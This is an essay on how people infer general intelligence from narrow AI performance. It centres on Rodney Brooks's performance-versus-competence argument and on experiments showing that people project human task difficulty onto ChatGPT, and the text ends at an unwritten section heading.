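# Inferring general intelligence from narrow AI performance, and what the inference does in debates about AI risk

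## The argument and its terms

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Since 2015 he has argued that people misjudge AI because they judge machines the way they judge one another. When they see someone do one thing well, they expect that person to do related things well. Brooks argues that this habit serves them well with people, but that when they apply it to a machine, they credit it with far more ability than it has, and some come to fear it.

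Brooks has repeatedly used the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. If a person looks at it and tells us what is going on, we expect that person to be able to answer other questions too. Brooks (2017), in an essay on why predictions about AI go wrong, listed some of them: what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether a person can eat it, whether a three-month-old can play, and whether today's weather is suitable. We would not expect as much of someone from another culture who did not know what was happening in the picture.

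The image-labelling software of 2017 routinely labelled such photographs correctly, but it could not answer any of these questions because it could only label images.

In a lecture at Oxford, Brooks (2018) traced the photograph to a 2014 *New York Times* article by John Markoff, which reported that a Google system had captioned the scene as a group of young people playing a game of Frisbee. Brooks said that the caption surprised most AI researchers, himself included. His point is about what people took the caption to mean, and he has never disputed that it was good.

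The way a labeller works helps explain why the inference failed. In the simplified account Brooks gave at Oxford, a labeller is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds up the results and passes the total on. Training sets those numbers so that the last layer gives the right label the highest score. This procedure doesn't require any information about what people do with a Frisbee, or that people have ages. Brooks also showed images that a second program had altered step by step until a network labelled meaningless patterns, with almost complete confidence, as a guitar or a penguin. His favourite was labelled as a school bus, though it resembled an American school bus only in some of its yellow colour.

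The labellers were still useful. A search engine can use their labels to find pictures from typed words. It returns several results, and the user supplies the understanding that the software lacks by picking out the relevant ones.

### Performance and competence

Brooks calls what the labeller had "performance" and what it lacked "competence". Performance is how well a person or system does on a particular observed task. Competence is the wider ability that would let them also do related tasks that nobody has observed. Observers see only performance and have to infer competence from it.

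People constantly infer each other's general competence from how they perform a particular task, and this usually works well. Brooks gives some everyday examples. When a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions in our own language, we try asking how to pay on the buses too. A teenager who has connected a game console to the household wifi can probably also connect a tablet. We make the same kind of inference from failure. If a hardware store employee sends us to the garden tools when we asked for an electrical fitting, we conclude that this person does not know the store and do not go back to them to ask about bathroom fixtures.

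The habit is selective, because it draws on what we know about which human skills go together. Brooks points out that we expect someone who drives a manual car to be able to drive an automatic, but might not expect a North American who drives an automatic to be able to drive a manual. He also concedes that the habit can mislead us about other people, and he attributes racism, sexism and class prejudice to such misjudgements of those outside one's own group.

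Brooks's complaint about machines first concerned narrow systems, which are AI systems built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or labelling images. General intelligence is the ability, which comes in degrees, to do or learn to do a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Brooks uses "artificial general intelligence" more strictly, for autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. He thinks such agents are possible in principle but much further away than most commentators suppose.

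A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is a system that developers train on large amounts of text and that answers questions and carries out tasks users give it in words. LLMs are less clearly narrow than image labellers, since one model handles many kinds of request, and only measurement can settle how far their competence reaches. Researchers do much of this measuring with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. A benchmark score records performance on those tasks, so anyone who reads a high score as a sign of wider ability is making the kind of inference that Brooks questions.

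### How the argument developed

Brooks (2015) first made the argument with examples about chess and babies, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, his response to the website Edge's 2015 question about machines that think. He began with the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2015, dozens of programs that ran on a laptop had higher rankings than any human had ever reached. These programs search through a branching tree of possible moves and score the positions at the ends of the branches. The only explanation they provide for why one move is better than another is that it leads to a part of the tree where the opponent has fewer good options. A strong human player can teach by explaining what kinds of move are good and why, but someone who practises against a program has to work out all the lessons themselves.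 Brooks concluded that computers perform better than people at chess but have nowhere near human competence at it.

Competence at chess, as he uses the word, includes explaining and teaching the game. A reader who counted only wins would call the same program fully competent, so the gap between performance and competence depends partly on which related tasks one includes.

A neural network had correctly labelled another photograph as showing a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks granted that AI practitioners would not have predicted so good a result five years earlier. But the network had only estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a baby. It could not rule out impossible arrangements of eyes and feet, so it could have given the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. A robot also could not have used the network's output to work out where to reach to pick the baby up or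 change its diaper.

Brooks went directly from these two cases to fears that AI systems will run out of control and conquer people or make them irrelevant, which he called "not even remotely well grounded". In his view, people who held these fears were treating one capability as if it could be exchanged for another. He compared them to someone who sees more efficient car engines and concludes that warp drives are coming soon.

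In 2016 he began to say more about who was making the mistake. KERA's *SXSW* (2016), a Texas broadcaster's report from the festival, records his claim in March that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking overestimated how close the field was to superhuman intelligence. It also includes an early form of the Frisbee example, in which he asked whether a photo app that might detect the game could tell you the rules, or what play is. He gave the shortest version of the argument in a June radio interview, WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything*. He said that we have a good model of how a person's performance carries over to other things, but that a computer's may not carry over in the same way. For example, we would expect a chess grandmaster to be able to play tic-tac-toe, but the chess programs cannot. He said that scientists and engineers outside AI, and people in general, were misreading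 performance in this way.

The remark about who worries became an argument of its own in July 2017. Musk had just called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faces and had asked for regulation before it was too late. He meant an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Two days later Brooks replied at a robotics event that the technology news site TechCrunch had organised at MIT. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he said that those who give such warnings have in common that "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that people in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level. Robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon agreed with him at the same event.

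Brooks's essay of September 2017 gives the fullest version of the argument, listing the confusion of performance with competence as one of seven errors that lead to mistaken predictions about AI. For each error, Brooks noted which predictions it affects most. He thought this one distorts predictions of artificial general intelligence, of a "singularity" in which AI takes over its own improvement, and of capable machines whose values differ from ours. He attributed the prediction that machines will come to dislike people and set out to destroy them to other errors, including a reliance on Hollywood plots. The seven also include treating all progress as exponential and forgetting how slowly factories and cars get replaced. Brooks therefore treated the inference from performance to competence as one of several sources of overestimates. He also thought that people probably underestimate what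 AI will do in the long run.

### Suitcase words

Language contributes to the error. Brooks borrows the term "suitcase words" from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, for words that carry many different meanings. His usual example is "learn". Learning to use chopsticks has little in common with learning the tune of a new song, and learning to write code differs from learning one's way around a city. Using one verb for all of them does little harm between people, because listeners know from experience what each kind of learning involves.

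The word "learn" misleads people when it is applied to machines, because they picture a person taking up a new subject and making quick progress. Brooks wrote in 2017 that machine learning required engineers to prepare each new problem by hand, writing special code to process the inputs, assembling special training data and designing a suitable learning structure. "Play" misleads in a similar way. A good human player can cope with a small change in the rules of a game, but according to Brooks, neither Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, nor AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, could do so.

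Brooks also describes how such words reach the public. A research group gets a machine to do one small part of what people mean by reading or imagining, and may describe the result with care. The institution's press office then issues a release, the qualification is lost, and the result is a headline about a machine that reads or imagines. He listed 22 verbs with this history, from "anticipate" to "write", and said that researchers had published papers on a narrow sliver of each. At Oxford he added that investors used to call him to insist that his company's robots must have "learning". Suitcase words are thus a second source of the mistaken inference, since a person who has never watched the system do anything can still read the verb and assume the competence that usually comes with it.

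Brooks has since applied the argument to LLMs and humanoid robots. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he argued that people assume an LLM's fluent language reflects reasoning and knowledge, since fluent people usually have both, and that a robot's human shape implies that it will do whatever a human can. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he attributed the current excitement about both to an assumption that these particular technologies will be able to do everything anyone might want. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he dismissed the public demonstrations of humanoid robots as "theater".

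### Four claims

Brooks presents all this as a single argument. It contains four claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on them:

- People generalise from the performance of AI systems as they do from the performance of other people.
- The skills of AI systems do not come together as human skills do.
- Fear of AI rests on the overestimate that results.
- The people who fear AI do not work in AI.

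How people generalise from an AI system's performance is a question of psychology. An experimenter can show people a system's successes and failures and ask what they expect of it next, without knowing what the system can do. Whether AI systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others is a question about the systems themselves, and one can answer it by scoring many systems on many tasks and checking whether the scores correlate. To learn whether fear of AI rests on an overestimate of its abilities, one has to read the arguments for AI risk and check whether their premises include the inference. Surveys can show who is worried, but the answer depends on who counts as working in AI.

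Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. People might project human patterns onto a machine and be right, if its skills happened to occur together as ours do. Or AI skills might be scattered and people might know it, so they would have no reason to overestimate AI. A claim could also be true of the image labellers of 2017 but false of a later LLM. Even where people do overestimate AI, those who fear it may have reasons that do not depend on how capable present systems are. Those reasons would still need an answer even if hardly anyone who worries about AI worked in the field.

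Brooks writes almost entirely about the overestimates this habit of inference produces, but it can also produce underestimates. Someone who sees a machine fail at something any child can do may dismiss it altogether, as the shopper in the hardware store dismisses the employee.

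## Why the inference works for people, and when it would work for machines

The shopper who gives up on the hardware store employee is relying on a pattern that psychologists have measured since Charles Spearman reported it in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The AI researcher Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls it well known that results on all intelligence tests correlate. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among test scores. Individuals still have strengths and weaknesses, so one good score makes another more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

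The general factor describes test scores but doesn't explain what causes them. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. If we measured many people's 100-metre times, marathon times, sit-ups and basketball throws, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could extract a general factor of fitness. That factor wouldn't show that a very fit person can do any physical task, since no human body could function on the surface of Venus. Intelligence tests likewise contain only tasks that people can do. The fact that human abilities correlate across these tasks is not, by itself, a reason to expect the same of something that isn't human.

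Part of the explanation must be how people acquire their skills. They have similar bodies, spend years growing up among other people and learn in similar ways. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so someone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities they could also have used to learn other things.

A shared upbringing matters even more in Brooks's Frisbee example. Almost any adult could answer his further questions, and describing the photograph well mostly shows that someone is one of those adults. The quality of the caption adds little to what we expect of them. A labelling program can produce the same caption without having had a body or a childhood, so it lacks the background that justified most of our expectations of the person.

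### A model of the inference

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a formal version of this reasoning, which they call the ability model. It assumes that success depends on one underlying ability and on how hard the task is. They took the idea from Item Response Theory, a family of statistical methods for estimating students' proficiency from their answers to standardised tests. One common version is

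P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - d)))

where a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the task and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. It rises towards 1 as ability pulls ahead and falls towards 0 as the task gets harder.

Suppose we meet a stranger whose ability is either low (0) or high (3), with equal odds. A hard task has difficulty 3 and an easy task has difficulty 0. A high-ability person succeeds at the hard task half the time, and a low-ability person about 5% of the time. If the stranger succeeds at it, the probability that they have high ability rises from 0.50 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.047), or about 0.91. High-ability people succeed at the easy task 95% of the time, and low-ability people 50% of the time. The stranger's success at the hard task should therefore raise our estimate of their chance at the easy task from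 0.73 to 0.91.

Other observations move the estimates by different amounts:

| What we observe | Probability of high ability | Expected success on another, easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Success on a hard task | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Success on an easy task | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Failure on a hard task | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Failure on an easy task | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Success on the hard task raises the estimate most, because a strong person is about ten times as likely as a weak one to manage it, but only about twice as likely to manage the easy task. Strong people rarely fail easy tasks, so failing one lowers the estimate most, and finding the right aisle is an easy task for someone who works in the store. Dreyfuss and Raux found in experiments that people reason about AI in much the same way.

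Now suppose the stranger is a machine whose skills on the two tasks are independent, as they would be if it ran an unrelated program for each. If it succeeds at the hard task, our expectation for the easy task should stay at 0.73, and anyone who raises it to 0.91 overestimates the machine. The same mistake leads to an underestimate if the machine fails the easy task. Someone using the ability model will then cut its expected success on the hard task from 0.27 to 0.09, although its chances have not changed.

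The inference can fail for a machine even if the machine has a single underlying ability. The ability model needs a difficulty for each task, and people may use human difficulty, the share of people who fail the task. Suppose the order is reversed for the machine, so that the task people find hard has difficulty 0 and the task people find easy has difficulty 3. Success at the task people find hard then raises the machine's expected success at the other task only from 0.27 to 0.34, while someone relying on human difficulty would expect 0.91.

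One success cannot show whether a machine's skills are linked. In the example, the machine has a 0.27 chance of succeeding at the hard task whether its skills are independent or come from one ability, so a success favours neither hypothesis. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so, and should give the machine about a 0.82 chance of succeeding at the easy task, halfway between 0.73 (if its skills are independent) and 0.91 (if they come from one ability).

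### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argues that developers can make a machine skilled at a task without improving its ability to handle anything else. They can build in what they know about the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or they can supply more training data. His limiting case is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the nearest stored one and copies its action. If the developers can generate unlimited examples, they can fill the table densely enough for the program to master the game, but it will still have almost no ability to deal with anything outside the game.

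Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, showed some of the same weakness. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. We would not expect a person who could beat the champions to lose reliably to weaker players.

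Chollet therefore separates skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently the system acquires new skills. His definition allows for what developers built in, how much experience the system had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. A single task can demonstrate intelligence in this sense only if the task is to learn a broad range of new ones. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes the definition because it discounts the advantage that large companies get from their data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

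The lookup table proves that high skill does not require wide ability, but not that any particular trained system resembles a lookup table. Chollet thought in 2019 that the deep-learning systems of the time did, and he cited evidence that they were brittle. He allowed that later methods might generalise better, and asked researchers to measure whether they do. He also accepted that skill is the right thing to measure when one only wants the system to do the task, such as playing chess.

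### First steps and borrowed names

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to a related inference, from one system's success to the progress of the whole field. He called it the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that existing programs lie on a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement to them is progress towards it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats an analogy that Dreyfus borrowed from his brother Stuart, who compared this assumption to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

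The analogy is persuasive because we already know that climbing trees does not lead to spaceflight, but nobody knows yet where a new AI technique will lead. Mitchell's own examples turned out differently. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, but its method proved of little use beyond board games. People also called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence, and its successors went on to do a much wider range of tasks. Dreyfus was right that an early success does not establish that a technique will lead to further progress, but it does not rule that out either.

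McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that assume what a researcher needs to show. McDermott advised researchers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether they can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott thought that researchers who chose such names would mislead themselves most of all, whereas Brooks's account of suitcase words is mainly about how press releases and headlines mislead the public.

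Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks, whose makers often name them after the skills they hope to test, such as reading comprehension or general language understanding. By 2021 the best systems had outscored humans on several of them, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of those skills, and on many of them a system could reach the right answers through statistical shortcuts.

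Mitchell lists four fallacies: believing that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, believing that what is easy for people is easy for machines, using wishful names, and believing that intelligence is all in the brain.

Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has encoded a vast history of dealing with the world in the sensory and motor parts of the brain, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. We are so good at perceiving and moving that we do not notice how much is involved. Mitchell found the same oversight when researchers at Google DeepMind described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Go is challenging for people,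 but the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that charades, which people find easy, would be much harder than Go for AI systems.

The list of such tasks changes, however. In 2021 Mitchell included carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, described LLM-generated text as difficult to distinguish from human writing. Assuming that whatever is easy for people must be hard for a machine therefore also leads to mistakes.

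The belief that intelligence is all in the brain is harder to call a fallacy, because whether general intelligence requires a body is an unsettled dispute about the nature of minds. Mitchell objects that almost all AI research assumes that intelligence needs no body. If human skills occur together partly because people have bodies, a system without a body may have some of those skills without the others.

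### Language and thought

Fluent language makes the inference especially tempting. What people say in everyday conversation depends on what they know, how they reason and what they want, so we judge their minds by what they say. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this habit leads people to assume anything good at language must be good at thinking.

"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" separates two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as how a verb agrees with its subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation.

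Language and reasoning rely on different parts of the human brain. In scanning experiments, the areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess, do sums and handle complicated social situations. Language and reasoning seem inseparable in ordinary conversation because most people have both. A system that acquires language in a different way than people do might acquire it without these other abilities.

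LLMs first learn by predicting missing words in text. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this is enough for a model to master formal competence, but not necessarily functional competence. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might encounter, scored 86% on a test of grammatical distinctions, while people scored 89%. On functional tasks, the models that Mahowald and colleagues reviewed performed unevenly and often needed special training or help from other programs. For example, they could correctly use the form "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax had improved, they had trouble concluding that the semantics had too.

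Those results concern models from 2024 or earlier and don't establish limits on later ones. Mahowald and colleagues also give a reason to expect some spread from language to other abilities. People put much of what they know into words, including common sense and science, so a system that learns from text can acquire non-linguistic abilities too. Image labellers did not have this source of knowledge. Because an LLM's skills share an origin in text, they could go together, though not necessarily in the same pattern as in people.

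### Failures that come from the test

Mahowald and colleagues also describe the reverse mistake, in which some critics conclude from a model's poor reasoning that it must be a poor model of language. Both mistakes assume that anything good at language must also be good at thought.

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should guard against reading too much into machines' failures, as psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to do. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, he uses "competence" to mean the knowledge inside a system, whether or not its behaviour reveals it. An English speaker who says "I swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface,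 which suggests that they expect things to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He grew up with a human family and learned some signs and short phrases, but he never acquired the syntax. His failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak.

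Firestone proposes that experimenters comparing machines with people put human-like limits on the machine, machine-like limits on the people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For instance, people can usually describe an image however they like, while an image-labelling network may have to choose from a fixed list. Such a network cannot answer that an image shows nothing in particular, so the label "penguin" for one of the meaningless patterns that Brooks showed at Oxford may be partly a product of the test. The network's near-certainty is harder to explain this way.

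It remains unclear how much of the difference between human and machine vision comes from the testing. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* agrees with Firestone that comparisons mean little when the testing methods differ, but leaves open whether fairer tests would make the differences disappear. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) include a case study of how human bias can affect the interpretation of results, and show that several analytic tools can help researchers overcome it.

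Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar case for LLMs in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They point out that researchers often warn that a good score may not reflect competence, but almost never apply the same warning to a bad score. They call the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". It overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than a lack of the ability being tested.

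Some of these factors lie in how experimenters set the task. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English and by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that the question also tested the ability to make explicit judgements about grammar. In other research, people had outperformed models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

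A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Many LLMs do better at reasoning problems when they can write out intermediate steps. One experimental model repeats an internal computation a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. Given the same sentence, the same model favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more.

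A determined defender could blame every failure on the test. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring that the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can still disagree about which demands are separate. LLMs did well on puzzles that involve continuing a pattern of letters, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which the models did badly without a software tool. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the analogy.

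Millière and Rathkopf also reject what they call "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks a real ability if its method differs from ours. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people use a different one, whereas a table of memorised sums cannot, because it can't handle a new sum. Chollet would agree about the table, since he too looks for a method that extends to new cases, whether or not it is a human method.

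The human side of a comparison needs checking too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to measure other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics have examined AI performance sceptically but paid very little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance they compare it with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring people's mistakes.

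### The AI effect

A task often stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which is known as the "AI effect". Chollet quotes Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, who wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". He also quotes Reed, who complained that people would call him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, but that they stop calling a machine's feat intelligent once they know how it works.

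Chollet argues that the critics accused of moving the goalposts were right about the programs, and that the mistake lay in earlier beliefs about what the tasks required. In the 1970s many people thought chess required the whole range of rational thought. Human players do plan, remember and study, but a program can win by searching through moves without most of those abilities. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thinking. Chollet attributes the intelligence in such cases to the engineers.

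His reply explains chess well, but it cannot justify discounting every success by a machine. If critics did that, no result could count against the view that machines lack intelligence. Chollet avoids this by stating in advance that efficient learning across a broad range of new tasks would count as evidence of intelligence. The reason for withdrawing credit also matters. If a program turns out to copy its answers from a table, we have good grounds to expect less of it on other tasks, but merely learning how it works, or that people do the task differently, gives us no such grounds.

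### When narrow performance is evidence of wider ability

A machine's performance on one task is evidence of wider ability when the two are linked. The most direct way to check for a link is to see whether systems of the same kind that do well on that task also do well on others. If they do, the inference can work even if nobody knows why, as it does with human test scores. The systems must be similar because a correlation among LLMs is not evidence of one among chess programs. Observers also need to know which tasks are hard for such systems, because the order of difficulty may differ from the order for humans.

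How the system acquired its skill also matters, because success is most informative on a task that the developers did not prepare it for. Chollet therefore asks testers to control for built-in knowledge, the amount of training and how far the test goes beyond that training. Mahowald and colleagues warn that developers may have trained a model on the kind of task being tested, and that in extreme cases the training text includes the test questions. The model may then reproduce memorised answers and score far too high.

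A skill that extends to new cases should survive changes in the task. A model may judge correctly that one sentence follows from another only because the two share words, and when experimenters remove the overlap, its score can fall to chance. Success on several versions of a task is therefore better evidence than one impressive example. Researchers can sometimes also tell a general method from memorised answers by examining a network's internal workings. They have done this with small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Some of these networks kept getting new problems wrong even after they had formed a general method, because memorised answers interfered with it.

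Failures need similar checks. Before concluding that a system lacks an ability, testers can give it clearer instructions, more computation or a different way to respond. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes a growing body of such advice, much of it from researchers who study children and animals. One requirement is that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

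Outsiders often cannot carry out all of these checks. Mahowald and colleagues note that many companies keep their models closed, which makes it difficult or impossible to tell whether an improvement came from a generally better model or from training on similar tasks. Someone who sees such a model do one hard task well may be unable to find out whether its developers trained it specifically for that task.

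## Experiments on whether people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard

Brooks used anecdotes to support his claim that people judge machines as they judge one another. An experimenter can test the claim by asking people to predict an AI system's results on tasks that range from easy to hard for humans. If people judge the system as they would a person, they should predict worse results on tasks that are harder for humans, whether or not the system does worse on them.

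Dreyfuss and Raux ran a series of experiments on this in 2023 and 2024. They call the habit they were looking for human projection, which means expecting that whatever predicts human success or failure on a task also predicts an AI system's. They treat it as a matter of degree. In their model, the difficulty that someone attributes to a task for an AI system is

perceived difficulty = λ × (human difficulty) + (1 - λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

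where λ is 0 for someone who does not project at all and 1 for someone who projects completely. They derive this by assuming that people take human difficulty as a first guess and then correct it with whatever they know about the system. The less reliable that knowledge is, the less they correct the guess and the closer λ comes to 1.

### The mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks with clear right answers, so they chose 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, at levels from fourth grade to high school. Many of the problems were not available online, so ChatGPT could not have been trained on them. To measure how hard the problems were for people, the researchers paid adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to solve samples of them. On average, about 41 people attempted each problem,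 and the share who got it wrong ranged from zero to more than 90%.

They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. People got about 95% of the easiest tenth of the problems right and about 21% of the hardest tenth. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easy ones and far better on the hard ones. How hard people found a problem accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

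### What people expected of ChatGPT

In the first experiment, 222 participants predicted how another participant had done and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. Each participant answered ten problems and, after each one, gave the percentage chance that the other person or ChatGPT had got it right. Accurate predictions earned money. The instructions for the ChatGPT group never mentioned human test-takers, so they did not prompt participants to compare ChatGPT with people.

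Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found hard. In the lines Dreyfuss and Raux fitted to the predictions, each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem lowered the predicted chance of success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Predictions for ChatGPT ran from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, but its real success rate stayed near 80% however hard people found the problem. Participants therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

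Participants were much better at predicting people's performance on the problems than ChatGPT's. Their predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in people's results and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

The slope for ChatGPT is about half the slope for people, which could mean that participants projected only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another explanation, that people think machines are better than humans at mathematics. A very able solver's performance falls less as problems get harder, so the slope would be flatter even if participants projected completely. To check this, they looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, and found a slope of -0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the group supplied only 245 predictions.

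Participants had also just tried to solve each problem themselves. The attempt showed them how hard the problem was for a person, and may have made them think more about human difficulty than people do when they just give a chatbot a task.

### How one result changed expectations

Under the ability model, a success should raise expectations more if the task was hard, and a failure should lower them more if it was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this in the last part of the same experiment, with 809 participants predicting ChatGPT's results and 231 predicting a person's. Each participant made a prediction about a hard problem. They then learned whether ChatGPT, or the person, had solved a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard, and made a second prediction about the original one.

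Both effects appeared for ChatGPT as well as for people. We can get a rough idea of their size by multiplying the slopes that the researchers report by the difference in human difficulty between the easy and hard problems they revealed:

| What participants saw | Effect on predictions about a person | Effect on predictions about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem instead of an easy one | about 16 points higher | about 13 points higher |
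| Failure on an easy problem instead of a hard one | about 11 points lower | about 5 points lower |

Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, quotes Raux's summary that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". The reaction to easy mistakes was clearly weaker, possibly because participants also reasoned directly from one problem to a similar one. They were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a result on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant. That would strengthen the effect of a hard success and weaken the effect of an easy failure.

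The failure results also need some caution because more participants misunderstood the question after seeing ChatGPT fail, and the researchers excluded and replaced those participants. The people who remained may not have been quite comparable with those who saw it succeed.

Participants made their second predictions only about hard problems, so this experiment did not measure the inference in Brooks's Frisbee example, from an impressive result to simple abilities. Raux (2023) explained this choice in *Human learning about AI performance*, the plan he registered before the experiment began. Leaving out easy problems meant dividing participants into fewer groups, and people already gave ChatGPT more than a 90% chance of solving easy ones, so a success could raise that estimate only a little. People did expect ChatGPT to manage simple problems, as Brooks would predict, but they expected this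 before the researchers had shown them any of its results in mathematics.

### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects completely may never discover where an AI system is weak, even after using it regularly and seeing many results. In their model, a firm has an easy task and a hard task and can give each to people or to an AI system. The firm knows how able its people are but must infer the system's ability from its results. A choice is stable if it looks best to the firm given its belief about the system, and that belief is the one that best fits the results the choice produces. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

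Using AI for only one of the tasks is never stable, even when it is the best choice. Suppose people succeed at the easy task 78% of the time and at the hard task 23% of the time, while the AI system succeeds at each 66% of the time. The firm should use AI only for the hard task, but if it does, it sees the system succeed at 66% of tasks that its people usually fail. By the ability model's formula, a person who could do that would succeed at about 96% of the easy tasks, so the firm gives the system the easy tasks as well.

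It then finds that the system succeeds at only 66% of the easy tasks. But a firm that believes in a single ability has to fit both results with one value. The best-fitting value implies that the system should succeed at about 90% of the easy tasks and 42% of the hard ones. Both figures are higher than the human success rates, so the firm keeps using AI for everything.

Never using AI is also always stable. A firm that starts with a low enough opinion of the system never tries it, and so never sees anything that would change its mind. Dreyfuss and Raux also consider a technology that improves over time. A firm that projects adopts it too late, some time after AI has become better than people at one of the tasks. It then uses AI for both tasks, including the one that people still do better.

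These results assume that people keep their beliefs even when clear evidence contradicts them. The firm in the example would have to keep believing that the success rate on easy tasks was 90% while its own records showed 66%. A real manager might compare 66% with 78% and take the easy tasks back.

### Sixty decisions with Morgan or a black box

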